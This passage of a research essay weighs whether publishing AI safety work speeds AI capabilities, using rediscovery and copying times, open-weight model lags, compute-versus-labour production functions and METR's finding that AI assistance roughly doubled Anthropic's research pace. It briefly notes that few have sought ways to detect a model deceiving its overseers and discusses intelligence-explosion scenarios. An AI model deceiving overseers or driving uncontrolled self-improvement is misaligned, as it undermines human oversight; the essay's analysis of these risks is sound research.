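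Clancy suggests that an important idea might therefore face a 10% chance of rediscovery each year instead of 2–3%. The chance that nobody finds it in 20 years would then be only 12%, which makes rediscovery close to inevitable. But the expected rediscovery time would still be about ten years, far too long to say that the first discoverer made no difference. An expected time of six months requires a combined rate of 2 a year, as with the five teams in the previous section.

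Rates that high require people to see the problem and want it solved now. It isn't enough for the solution to prove important later. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines, which more than 150 teams were trying to develop in 2020. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of never being found are those whose importance becomes clear only afterward, because few people were trying to find them.

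Shared tools and information also make it more likely that several teams will find the same thing. As Bikard puts it, "People have the same ideas because they live in the same world." Kang and Bekkers tested this on engineers developing technical standards for mobile phones. Companies compete to patent anything a standard requires, since every phone maker then has to pay for a licence. Kang and Bekkers used attendance lists and minutes from 77 meetings to see which engineers had met and which companies had received the same documents. Meeting in person and receiving the same documents both made similar inventions more likely. Meeting had the stronger effect, raising the likelihood by a factor of up to about five.

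This partly supports the defence. Every company would have received a list of unsolved technical problems even if one engineer had stayed at home. But if an engineer came up with an idea only after talking to the eventual discoverer, we can't assume that engineer would have found it alone.

### Examples from machine learning

Machine learning has nothing like the Protein Data Bank, so there are no comparable rates for it. It has many examples of independent discovery, which are open to the same objection as Ogburn and Thomas's list, but they still show how long the gaps between discoveries can be.

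The variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data into a short code and generate new data from such codes. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted their paper describing it on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted essentially the same idea 27 days later. Both groups combined neural networks with a statistical technique that many researchers already knew.

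In an even closer case, a day apart in November 2016, Chris Maddison and colleagues and Eric Jang and colleagues posted the same method for training networks that make discrete choices. Papers cluster around conference deadlines, and a major one fell that week, so one group may have had the idea months before the other. Both groups also had ties to Google, so they may not have been fully independent.

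Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise step by step, took much longer. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in March 2015. Although anybody could have read the paper, few people took the method up, and more than four years passed before Yang Song and Stefano Ermon arrived at a closely related one from a different starting point in July 2019. Jonathan Ho and colleagues connected the two in June 2020 and produced images good enough to attract wide interest.

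With scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decrease as developers add data or compute, it is harder to say what the discovery was. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that errors fall along a predictable curve as training data grows, in tasks such as translation and speech recognition. OpenAI's better-known paper, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, appeared in January 2020. It extended the measurements to model size and compute, and gave advice on how to divide a compute budget. It also cited the Baidu paper, so this was not an unaided rediscovery. If OpenAI had not published, the basic pattern would have been public anyway. What the field would have lacked is the advice on compute, and the Baidu paper is no guide to how long others would have taken to work that out. (How fast others could copy a finished model, which Ben Cottier has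 estimated for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, is a separate matter.)

### Do safety-motivated ideas have rivals?

Several teams do find some methods independently, such as one that makes chatbots follow instructions, because customers will pay for it and company engineers use much the same tools as safety researchers. Fewer people have looked for a way to check whether a future model is deceiving its overseers, because for a long time hardly anyone needed one to sell a product.

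This pattern supports the defence that someone else would have found the idea anyway. Companies will most eagerly adopt safety ideas that improve their products, and their own engineers are also most likely to find those ideas. An idea that no company wants may take decades to rediscover, but it is also unlikely to advance AI capabilities much.

Safety researchers often work on problems that they expect future systems to have, so they may solve one years before it costs any company money. Suppose that a safety team publishes a method two years before companies notice the problem, and that five other teams would then start looking for a solution, each finding one at a rate of 0.4 a year. The first of them would take six months on average, so the expected rediscovery time is two and a half years after publication. But if companies have no use for the method during the first two years, only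 the last six months affect their products. The full two and a half years count if the method makes a new product possible or persuades companies to want one. To judge a case, we therefore need to know what companies wanted when the method was published, which is easy to misjudge once every product uses it. Academic interest also matters, and some academics had published on learning from human preferences before safety researchers took up the subject.

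Safety researchers also duplicate one another's work. In September 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues showed that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts, could make a language model easier to interpret. Anthropic published a similar result about three weeks later. Either team was clearly replaceable, but both were working on a problem that Anthropic had publicised a year earlier, so without the safety field perhaps neither paper would have been written. The work of Zeyu Yun and colleagues is a better guide to whether the field as a whole was replaceable, because they were not part of that effort and had applied a related technique to language models in March 2021.

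## How fast do AI laboratories reproduce an idea once it is known?

Nobody records unfinished ideas in machine learning, so several researchers have used the dates on which companies announce their models to measure how quickly one developer catches up with another. Nearly all of their figures are *copying times*, meaning how long others take to reproduce a result after they have seen it or learned that it exists. The defence of publication depends instead on rediscovery times, or how long others would take to find the result on their own.

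Copying a method is normally quicker than discovering it independently. A team that would have found a method by itself in eight months can still do so after somebody announces it, but the announcement may let it finish in two. Copying time is therefore a minimum for rediscovery time, not a maximum, so it is a mistake to argue that rivals who matched a result within four months would have found it within four months anyway.

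### GPT-3 and the models that followed

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ben Cottier's late-2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace how other developers came to have similar models.

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3 itself. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which roughly means they learned to predict text, took at least 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, and were about as capable as GPT-3 or better. The other two were clearly weaker, but Cottier included them because they were interesting for other reasons.

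DeepMind trained a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out. It didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so anyone going by publication dates would have put the gap at about a year and a half. It took 23 months for anyone to replicate GPT-3 deliberately and share the result. Meta did so in May 2022 with OPT-175B, which researchers could apply to download.

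Going by Cottier's estimates, about 16 of Meta's 23 months passed before it started work on OPT. The project then took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta took another four months to publish. By the time Meta started, the job had become much cheaper, partly because Meta had newer chips. Cottier puts the compute for the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT. With experiments and failed attempts included, the estimates are about $49 million and $6 million.

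Compute was the main obstacle overall, followed by finding people who knew how to train models of that size. In the average project, compute cost about 16 times as much as labour. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote, even though a cloud company had given it free compute. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or state laboratory had publicly built a GPT-3-like model on its own within two years. A lack of ideas delayed few of these groups, because most of the necessary insights were already public.

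DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the hardware, data and engineers. Rethink Priorities attributes their delay to not yet realising how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size. This fits Cottier's ranking of what sped up the spread of GPT-3-like models, which puts publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. Excitement grew most when people outside OpenAI tried the model and posted demonstrations on Twitter, some time after the paper came out.

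Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier couldn't separate the effect of GPT-3's publicity from the effects of the paper or of what insiders already knew. Gopher also wasn't simply a copy of GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models for use in alignment research soon after his move, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". The seven months therefore include work that DeepMind was doing anyway.

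Cottier also made an estimate that is closer to a rediscovery time. If OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, Cottier estimated that another developer would have needed about six months to discover one or the other, again with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is shorter than the seven months DeepMind took with the papers because a laboratory can work out scaling laws from a series of small models, which is easier than training a large one.

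The six-month estimate is also a personal judgement, and a related calculation shows how uncertain it is. Cottier estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than expected. Two readings of the trend in training compute gave 25 and 2 months, and one researcher's opinion gave 12. Cottier combined these into a weighted average of 11 months. The six-month estimate also assumes that OpenAI builds GPT-3 and keeps quiet about it. If OpenAI had never built it, no insiders could have told other companies about it, and rediscovery might have taken longer.

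### AlphaFold 2 and o1

GPT-3 came with a detailed paper. In two later cases, rivals came close to a result before its discoverer had published the full method.

On 30 November 2020 the organisers of CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had won by a wide margin. DeepMind outlined its approach at the contest's conference but did not release the full method and code until July 2021. By mid-June, less than seven months after the announcement, Minkyung Baek, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington had posted RoseTTAFold. The program drew on DeepMind's outline and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, though the academic group had much less compute.

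Baker's laboratory had also entered the contest, without help from DeepMind, and had come second, a long way behind it. Its researchers had already worked on the problem for many years, so they probably would not have closed most of the gap in the next seven months without learning anything from DeepMind. The rediscovery time was therefore probably longer than the copying time, though we can't tell from the contest how much longer.

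OpenAI disclosed even less about o1-preview, its first "reasoning" model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. It released the model on 12 September 2024 without publishing the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, and described its training method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

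The interval doubles if reproducing the idea also means matching o1's benchmark scores. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, scored R1 12.1 points below o1 on a set of benchmarks from that period. DeepSeek closed this gap only with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. January is the better date for the spread of the idea, since DeepSeek clearly had a working method by then, while May is better for the spread of the full capability.

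This case supports the defence of publication more than AlphaFold 2 does. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by the middle of 2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models use more compute while they answer. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It may already have been working towards a reasoning model, in which case the rediscovery time was not much longer than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. But o1-preview showed DeepSeek that the approach worked well enough to be worth a large effort, and nobody outside the company knows how much that changed its plans.

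### How far behind are open-weight models?

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters anyone can download. The best AI models are nearly always closed, so researchers often measure how quickly capabilities spread by asking how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the latest results from the index's cybersecurity version. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

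| Source and date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | general capability, on a different index | 3 months |

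Epoch AI's general figures for how long open models take to catch up with closed ones depend heavily on what counts as catching up. In October 2025 Epoch AI required only that the difference in scores not be statistically significant, so it counted DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, as level with GPT-4, with 126, about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. The headline average of three months is rounded from 3.5, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag has also varied widely around that average. For a short time in 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model.

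Epoch AI used a similarly lenient rule in May 2026. It recalculated the scores from random resamplings of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamplings. This rule gave a lag of four months, but the lag would be six months if the open model's actual score had to be higher. A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a pace at which 8 points take about seven months.

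The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind. Four months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, from averaging over capability levels to averaging over days.

The average lag depends on which days are counted, because the lag grows until the next open model comes out. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind the closed model it matched when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. An average over all days will therefore usually be longer than an average over release days.

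The measured lag also depends on which developers count as followers. Epoch AI's 3-month figure covers open models from any country, including Meta's. In Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models from 2023 onward, the Chinese models lagged by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

The cybersecurity figures come from fewer tests, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index in October 2026. That puts it between GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162.

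AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests open models have been catching up. AISI made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, and it thinks this made them look slightly weaker than they are.

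### Catching up in three eras

Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras, picked benchmarks that mattered in each, and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era of AI development. In the first era, which was about making models larger, Llama 3.1 405B matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI released that model to developers. In the second, which began with o1-preview, open models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the third, the era of agents that carry out long tasks such as writing software, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

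The trend rests on only three data points, and the last one depends on a debatable choice. Cloutier and colleagues measured from the release of Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and did better on the benchmarks they had selected. Open models took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, which is well over half of the previous 8.5 months. Catching up has become faster with either starting point, but the time is no longer halving if measured from GPT-5.2.

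Their method does have an advantage for judging how fast ideas are copied. Each era began with a new way of making models more capable, so the time taken to match the era's first model is closer to the copying time of a particular idea than an average over all models is. That time still covers several ideas, because a successful agent also needs good training data and software that connects it to a computer.

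### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers can see the kinds of questions on public benchmarks and, as Cloutier and colleagues explain, build training exercises that closely resemble them. This raises a model's score by more than it improves the model's ability to do other work. Such training doesn't help on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on those than closed models do. A plausible reason is that open developers train more aggressively for the public ones.

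A little practice can hide much of the lag. If it adds 3 points more to an open model's ECI than to a closed model's, then at 14 points a year the lag looks two and a half months shorter than it is. The lag also seems to be longer on unusual tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, which few developers are likely to have practised for. Cloutier and colleagues found that the open model Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

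Closed developers also have models that outsiders can't test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months (218 days) before releasing it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, which is about 21 months after OpenAI first had the model. If a company never releases its best model, no public comparison includes it.

Those seven months are part of the leader's advantage, which starts when it has the model and can use it in its own research, but not part of the copying time, since outsiders can't start copying a model until they learn of it through a release or leak. Followers hold models back too, as DeepMind did with Gopher, so adding the delay only on the leader's side would exaggerate the gap.

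All of these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. When GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, the best closed models scored 171. We know how long ago closed models were at 160, but nobody could measure how long open models would take to reach 171. AISI similarly noted that although GLM-5.2 had matched the models of February, this did not show whether later open models would match the unusually sharp improvements of two closed models from April 2026.

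The most serious problem for judging replaceability is that a matching score doesn't show that a follower has found the leader's idea. The follower may have used another technique or better data, or trained its model on the outputs of the leader's model. A follower may also understand the idea perfectly and still score lower for lack of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A follower with so much less compute could trail by months even if it had read all of the leader's internal documents.

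A model's score also depends on hundreds of techniques. Trailing laboratories may have copied some within days of reading about them and never learned of others, so an average lag of four months is compatible with almost any copying time for any one technique.

### What the lags imply about a safety paper

Suppose again that a safety team publishes a training method in January that others would have found in September. If companies need five months to build it into their products, those products are ready in June instead of the following February, eight months earlier. If this takes ten months, they are ready in November instead of the following July, still eight months earlier.

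The copying time cancels out because rivals have to do the building work whether or not the paper is published. It cancels only partly if the rival would have discovered the method while building something, since some of the work would then already be done. So the lag between leaders and followers doesn't show how much difference publishing a paper made. The result depends on the eight months from January to September, which cannot be estimated from any of the measurements of open-weight models.

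Copying times are more useful for estimating the effect of withholding a paper when the method is going into a product anyway. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, yet DeepSeek had a comparable method after 130 days and a comparable model after eight and a half months. If a company has released a popular product that visibly depends on a new technique, rivals will try to reproduce the technique with or without a paper. Withholding the paper then delays them by at most the time they need to work out the method from the product, which for an idea comparable to o1 is probably several months rather than years. Copying times are less useful when no product uses the method, because the paper may be the only way rivals would hear of the idea.

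The lags may also be a poor guide to how quickly companies could adopt a typical safety method. Reproducing GPT-3 took millions of dollars and a team experienced in training very large models. A company that already has a language model can try a new way of fine-tuning it for a small fraction of that cost. If the paper includes code, copying the method could take a few weeks.

Of these estimates, only Cottier's six months concerns what would have happened without publication. It applies to a result that several rich companies were already close to, when the biggest of them had the necessary hardware. A safety paper on something that companies urgently want might face similar competition, and six months would then be a reasonable first guess, with the same wide interval. Six months is probably too short for a problem that companies have not yet noticed.

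Even for GPT-3, Cottier thought it plausible that OpenAI could have published later and still been first, though the evidence was too thin for confidence. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends that developers examine more carefully whether they are in a race before they publish.

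## Is AI progress limited by ideas or by computing power?

A new idea speeds up AI a great deal if ideas are scarce, but much less if compute is. Suppose a laboratory has forty promising ideas and enough compute to test ten of them this quarter. If a safety team publishes another, at best it replaces a slightly worse idea among the ten that the laboratory would have tested anyway. But if the laboratory's machines are idle because nobody has anything good to try, the laboratory can use them to test the new idea.

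Scarce compute also makes rediscovery slower. If only two of the five rival teams in the earlier example have enough compute to run the experiments needed to find the method, the expected rediscovery time rises from six months to 15 months. So if compute is the limit, a defender of publication can argue more strongly that one more idea hardly matters, but less strongly that others would soon have found it.

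When compute is scarce, an untested idea has to wait with all the others to be tested, but a paper that reports results saves its readers from running the experiments themselves. This helps laboratories that are short of compute the most. Papers on training methods normally report results, so scarce compute gives less assurance that they won't speed up AI than it would if they only proposed ideas.

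### A production function for research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^p + (1−a)L^p)^(1/p)

Here K is the compute available for research, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the pace of algorithmic progress. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The parameter p sets how easily one input can replace the other. At p = 1 they are interchangeable at a fixed rate. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas form. When p is negative, the inputs are complements, and no amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

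Suppose the weights are equal and K and L both start at 1, so that Y also starts at 1. If compute stays fixed while the number of researchers grows without limit, then with p = −0.2 the term L^p shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Research therefore can't become more than 32 times faster, however many researchers join and however clever they are. With p = −0.4, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times.

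| p | Pace with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

The three rows are close together at ten times the labour, and real companies seldom change their mix of staff and equipment by even that much. The data for estimating p therefore come mostly from the range where its value makes little difference. It matters much more at higher multiples, where going from 100 to 200 times today's labour raises the pace by 41% if p is 0 and by about 9% if p is −0.4.

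### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−p). Compute and labour substitute easily for each other if σ is above 1, and are complements if it is below 1.

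Their method relies on prices. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with machines should respond by buying much more compute per employee, and a company that can't should respond very little. In their equation,

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

where w is the wage and r the price of compute, so σ is roughly the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to compute. The answer was 2.58. Put into the production function with equal weights, this gives a p of about 0.61, and a thousand times more labour would make research about 330 times faster.

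Whitfill and Wu then tried a different specification. A developer about to train a very large model learns little from an experiment on a tiny one, so the input that matters may be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. They measured this as a company's research compute divided by its training compute. Compute became cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies did not respond by replacing experiments with people, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, even a thousand times more researchers would achieve nothing extra without more experiments.

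The two specifications give very different answers, and each gave the same kind of answer in every robustness check. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. For the second specification, Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong. Both specifications also rely on only 27 observations, headcounts that don't separate researchers from other staff, and wages partly pieced together from job advertisements.

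The study shows that the disagreement is about whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If they are, clever researchers can get around a shortage of compute, but they can't if experiments have to grow along with the models.

The same distinction decides whether AI systems that do research could set off ever faster progress without new hardware. Whitfill and Wu use much the same growth equation as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, but with research labour as well as compute:

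dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here F is the production function, θ is a constant, and λ, at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. φ replaces the earlier 1 − β, so improvements get harder to find over time if φ is below 1 and easier if it is above 1. If compute and labour are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ exceeds 1, which they think possible. If they are complements, φ alone has to exceed 1. They find that fairly implausible, because human researchers with fixed resources would then be enough to cause an explosion.

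### How firm is the ceiling?

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) makes the most detailed case against a hard ceiling. The sceptics he answers take their values of p from other industries. Epoch AI, for instance, cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to p = −0.4. Davidson reports that economists' estimates range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

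Davidson gives several reasons why such estimates may not apply to automated AI research. Economists typically estimate p where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated researchers would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. And they tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and estimates of p move closer to zero. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks.

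Davidson also argues that experiments are the real input, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same hardware. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as Whitfill and Wu's second specification assumes. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This is a good argument against the extreme result of σ = 0. It is less decisive against a milder bottleneck, since the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same years and may have made up for the missing experiments.

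Davidson also rejects values of p that imply a maximum speed below 10 times today's, because he finds such a low limit implausible. This reply is weaker, since the sceptics believe the limit is low, and he concedes that they could accept the implication. Forethought estimates that p most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

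People who run the experiments gave more weight to the compute bottleneck. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times the labour, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Their guesses ranged from 2 to 20 times faster progress. In the production function, 900 times the labour makes progress about 5 times faster if p = −0.4, 10 times if p = −0.2, and 30 times if p = 0. The guesses are therefore compatible with most of the disputed range, though they are evidence against a p of exactly zero.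 They can't support much more than that, because the sample was only five people, found through the interviewers' own professional networks.

One researcher remarked that fine-tuning uses a small fraction of compute and is limited more by talent. This matters for safety research because many of the safety methods that companies have adopted, including RLHF, fine-tune an existing model. So even if compute limits AI research overall, it may not limit this part of it, and a good idea about fine-tuning may be worth more to a company than you would expect from the overall shortage of compute. Such an idea is also easier to rediscover, because more teams have enough compute to look for it.

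### How much of the progress comes from algorithms?

Whether ideas or computing power limits AI progress is a separate question from how much algorithmic improvements contribute to capabilities. Better algorithms could account for most of the improvement in AI models even if compute limits how quickly researchers find them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the contribution of better algorithms from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one covers the whole history of language models. Ho and colleagues assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, each expressed as a single number. Because many models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, they could put all the models and benchmarks on one scale,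 the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, the best models improved each year by about as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

A sixfold yearly gain is faster than the 3.5-fold gain that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used. At the sixfold rate, the field takes under three weeks, instead of four, to get 10% more out of the same compute. Any particular small improvement is therefore worth less when the field moves faster.

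Figures from inside Anthropic support the same conclusion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who is listed first on OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with his claim about algorithmic progress if researchers need compute mainly to find better algorithms.

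The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models may well have used more. But if outsiders overestimated the compute behind the rest, they probably underestimated the role of ideas. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If that is right, Anthropic has methods that well-funded rivals badly want but have not yet matched, which would be evidence that some valuable ideas about training don't get rediscovered within weeks.

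### A few large ideas or many small ones

A sixfold gain could come from about nineteen improvements of 10% each, or from one idea that triples efficiency and another that doubles it.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations from those years, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Using other people's papers, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested would add less than another tenfold. That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

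Comparing designs at different sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats the older LSTM networks by a margin that grows with the amount of compute. Extrapolating this trend to the largest models of 2023 accounts for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the other innovations tested showed little sign of mattering more at larger scale.

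There are reasons to doubt that a couple of breakthroughs produced nearly all the progress. The transformer combined several earlier ideas, including the attention mechanism at its centre, so counting it as one innovation makes progress look more concentrated than it was. The period also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a main source of improvement. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's post for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. All three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A study of the first stage would not have captured whatever made the later versions better.

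The dependence on scale also makes it harder to measure how much a new algorithm contributes. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), a design saves 10% of compute in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Crediting the whole fourfold gain to the design would ignore the part that came from the growth in compute. Davidson thinks this distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, when the scale has not changed much. He asks them to publish data that would test this.

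Even a weaker form of the finding changes how we should think about capabilities spillover. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI system for finding better algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, that equals about two days of ordinary progress, while an idea that triples efficiency equals more than seven months. If 199 of 200 safety papers each sped up progress by half a day and the other sped it up by seven months, that one paper would account for about two thirds of the total, before any allowance for how soon others would have found the same things.

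If real spillovers are even roughly this uneven, nearly every safety researcher can truthfully say that their own paper made no noticeable difference, but safety research as a whole could still have made one. A survey of typical papers would be a poor way to find out, since it would probably miss the few that matter.

Those few may be hard to recognise in advance. One researcher in Forethought's interviews suggested that RLHF might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A safety team that tries such a method on a small model sees no gain in capability and publishes in good faith, while a rival team that gets the same result drops the method. So when a method works only at large scale, counting everyone who could have had the idea overstates the competition, because only those who could have tried it on a large enough model would have seen the benefit.

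### When AI does the research

All the estimates of p apply when research labour is human and grows slowly, but that is changing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

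According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part most relevant to this question.

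Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies also have commercial motives for secrecy, but Anthropic evidently didn't expect its rivals to work out all of this information immediately on their own.

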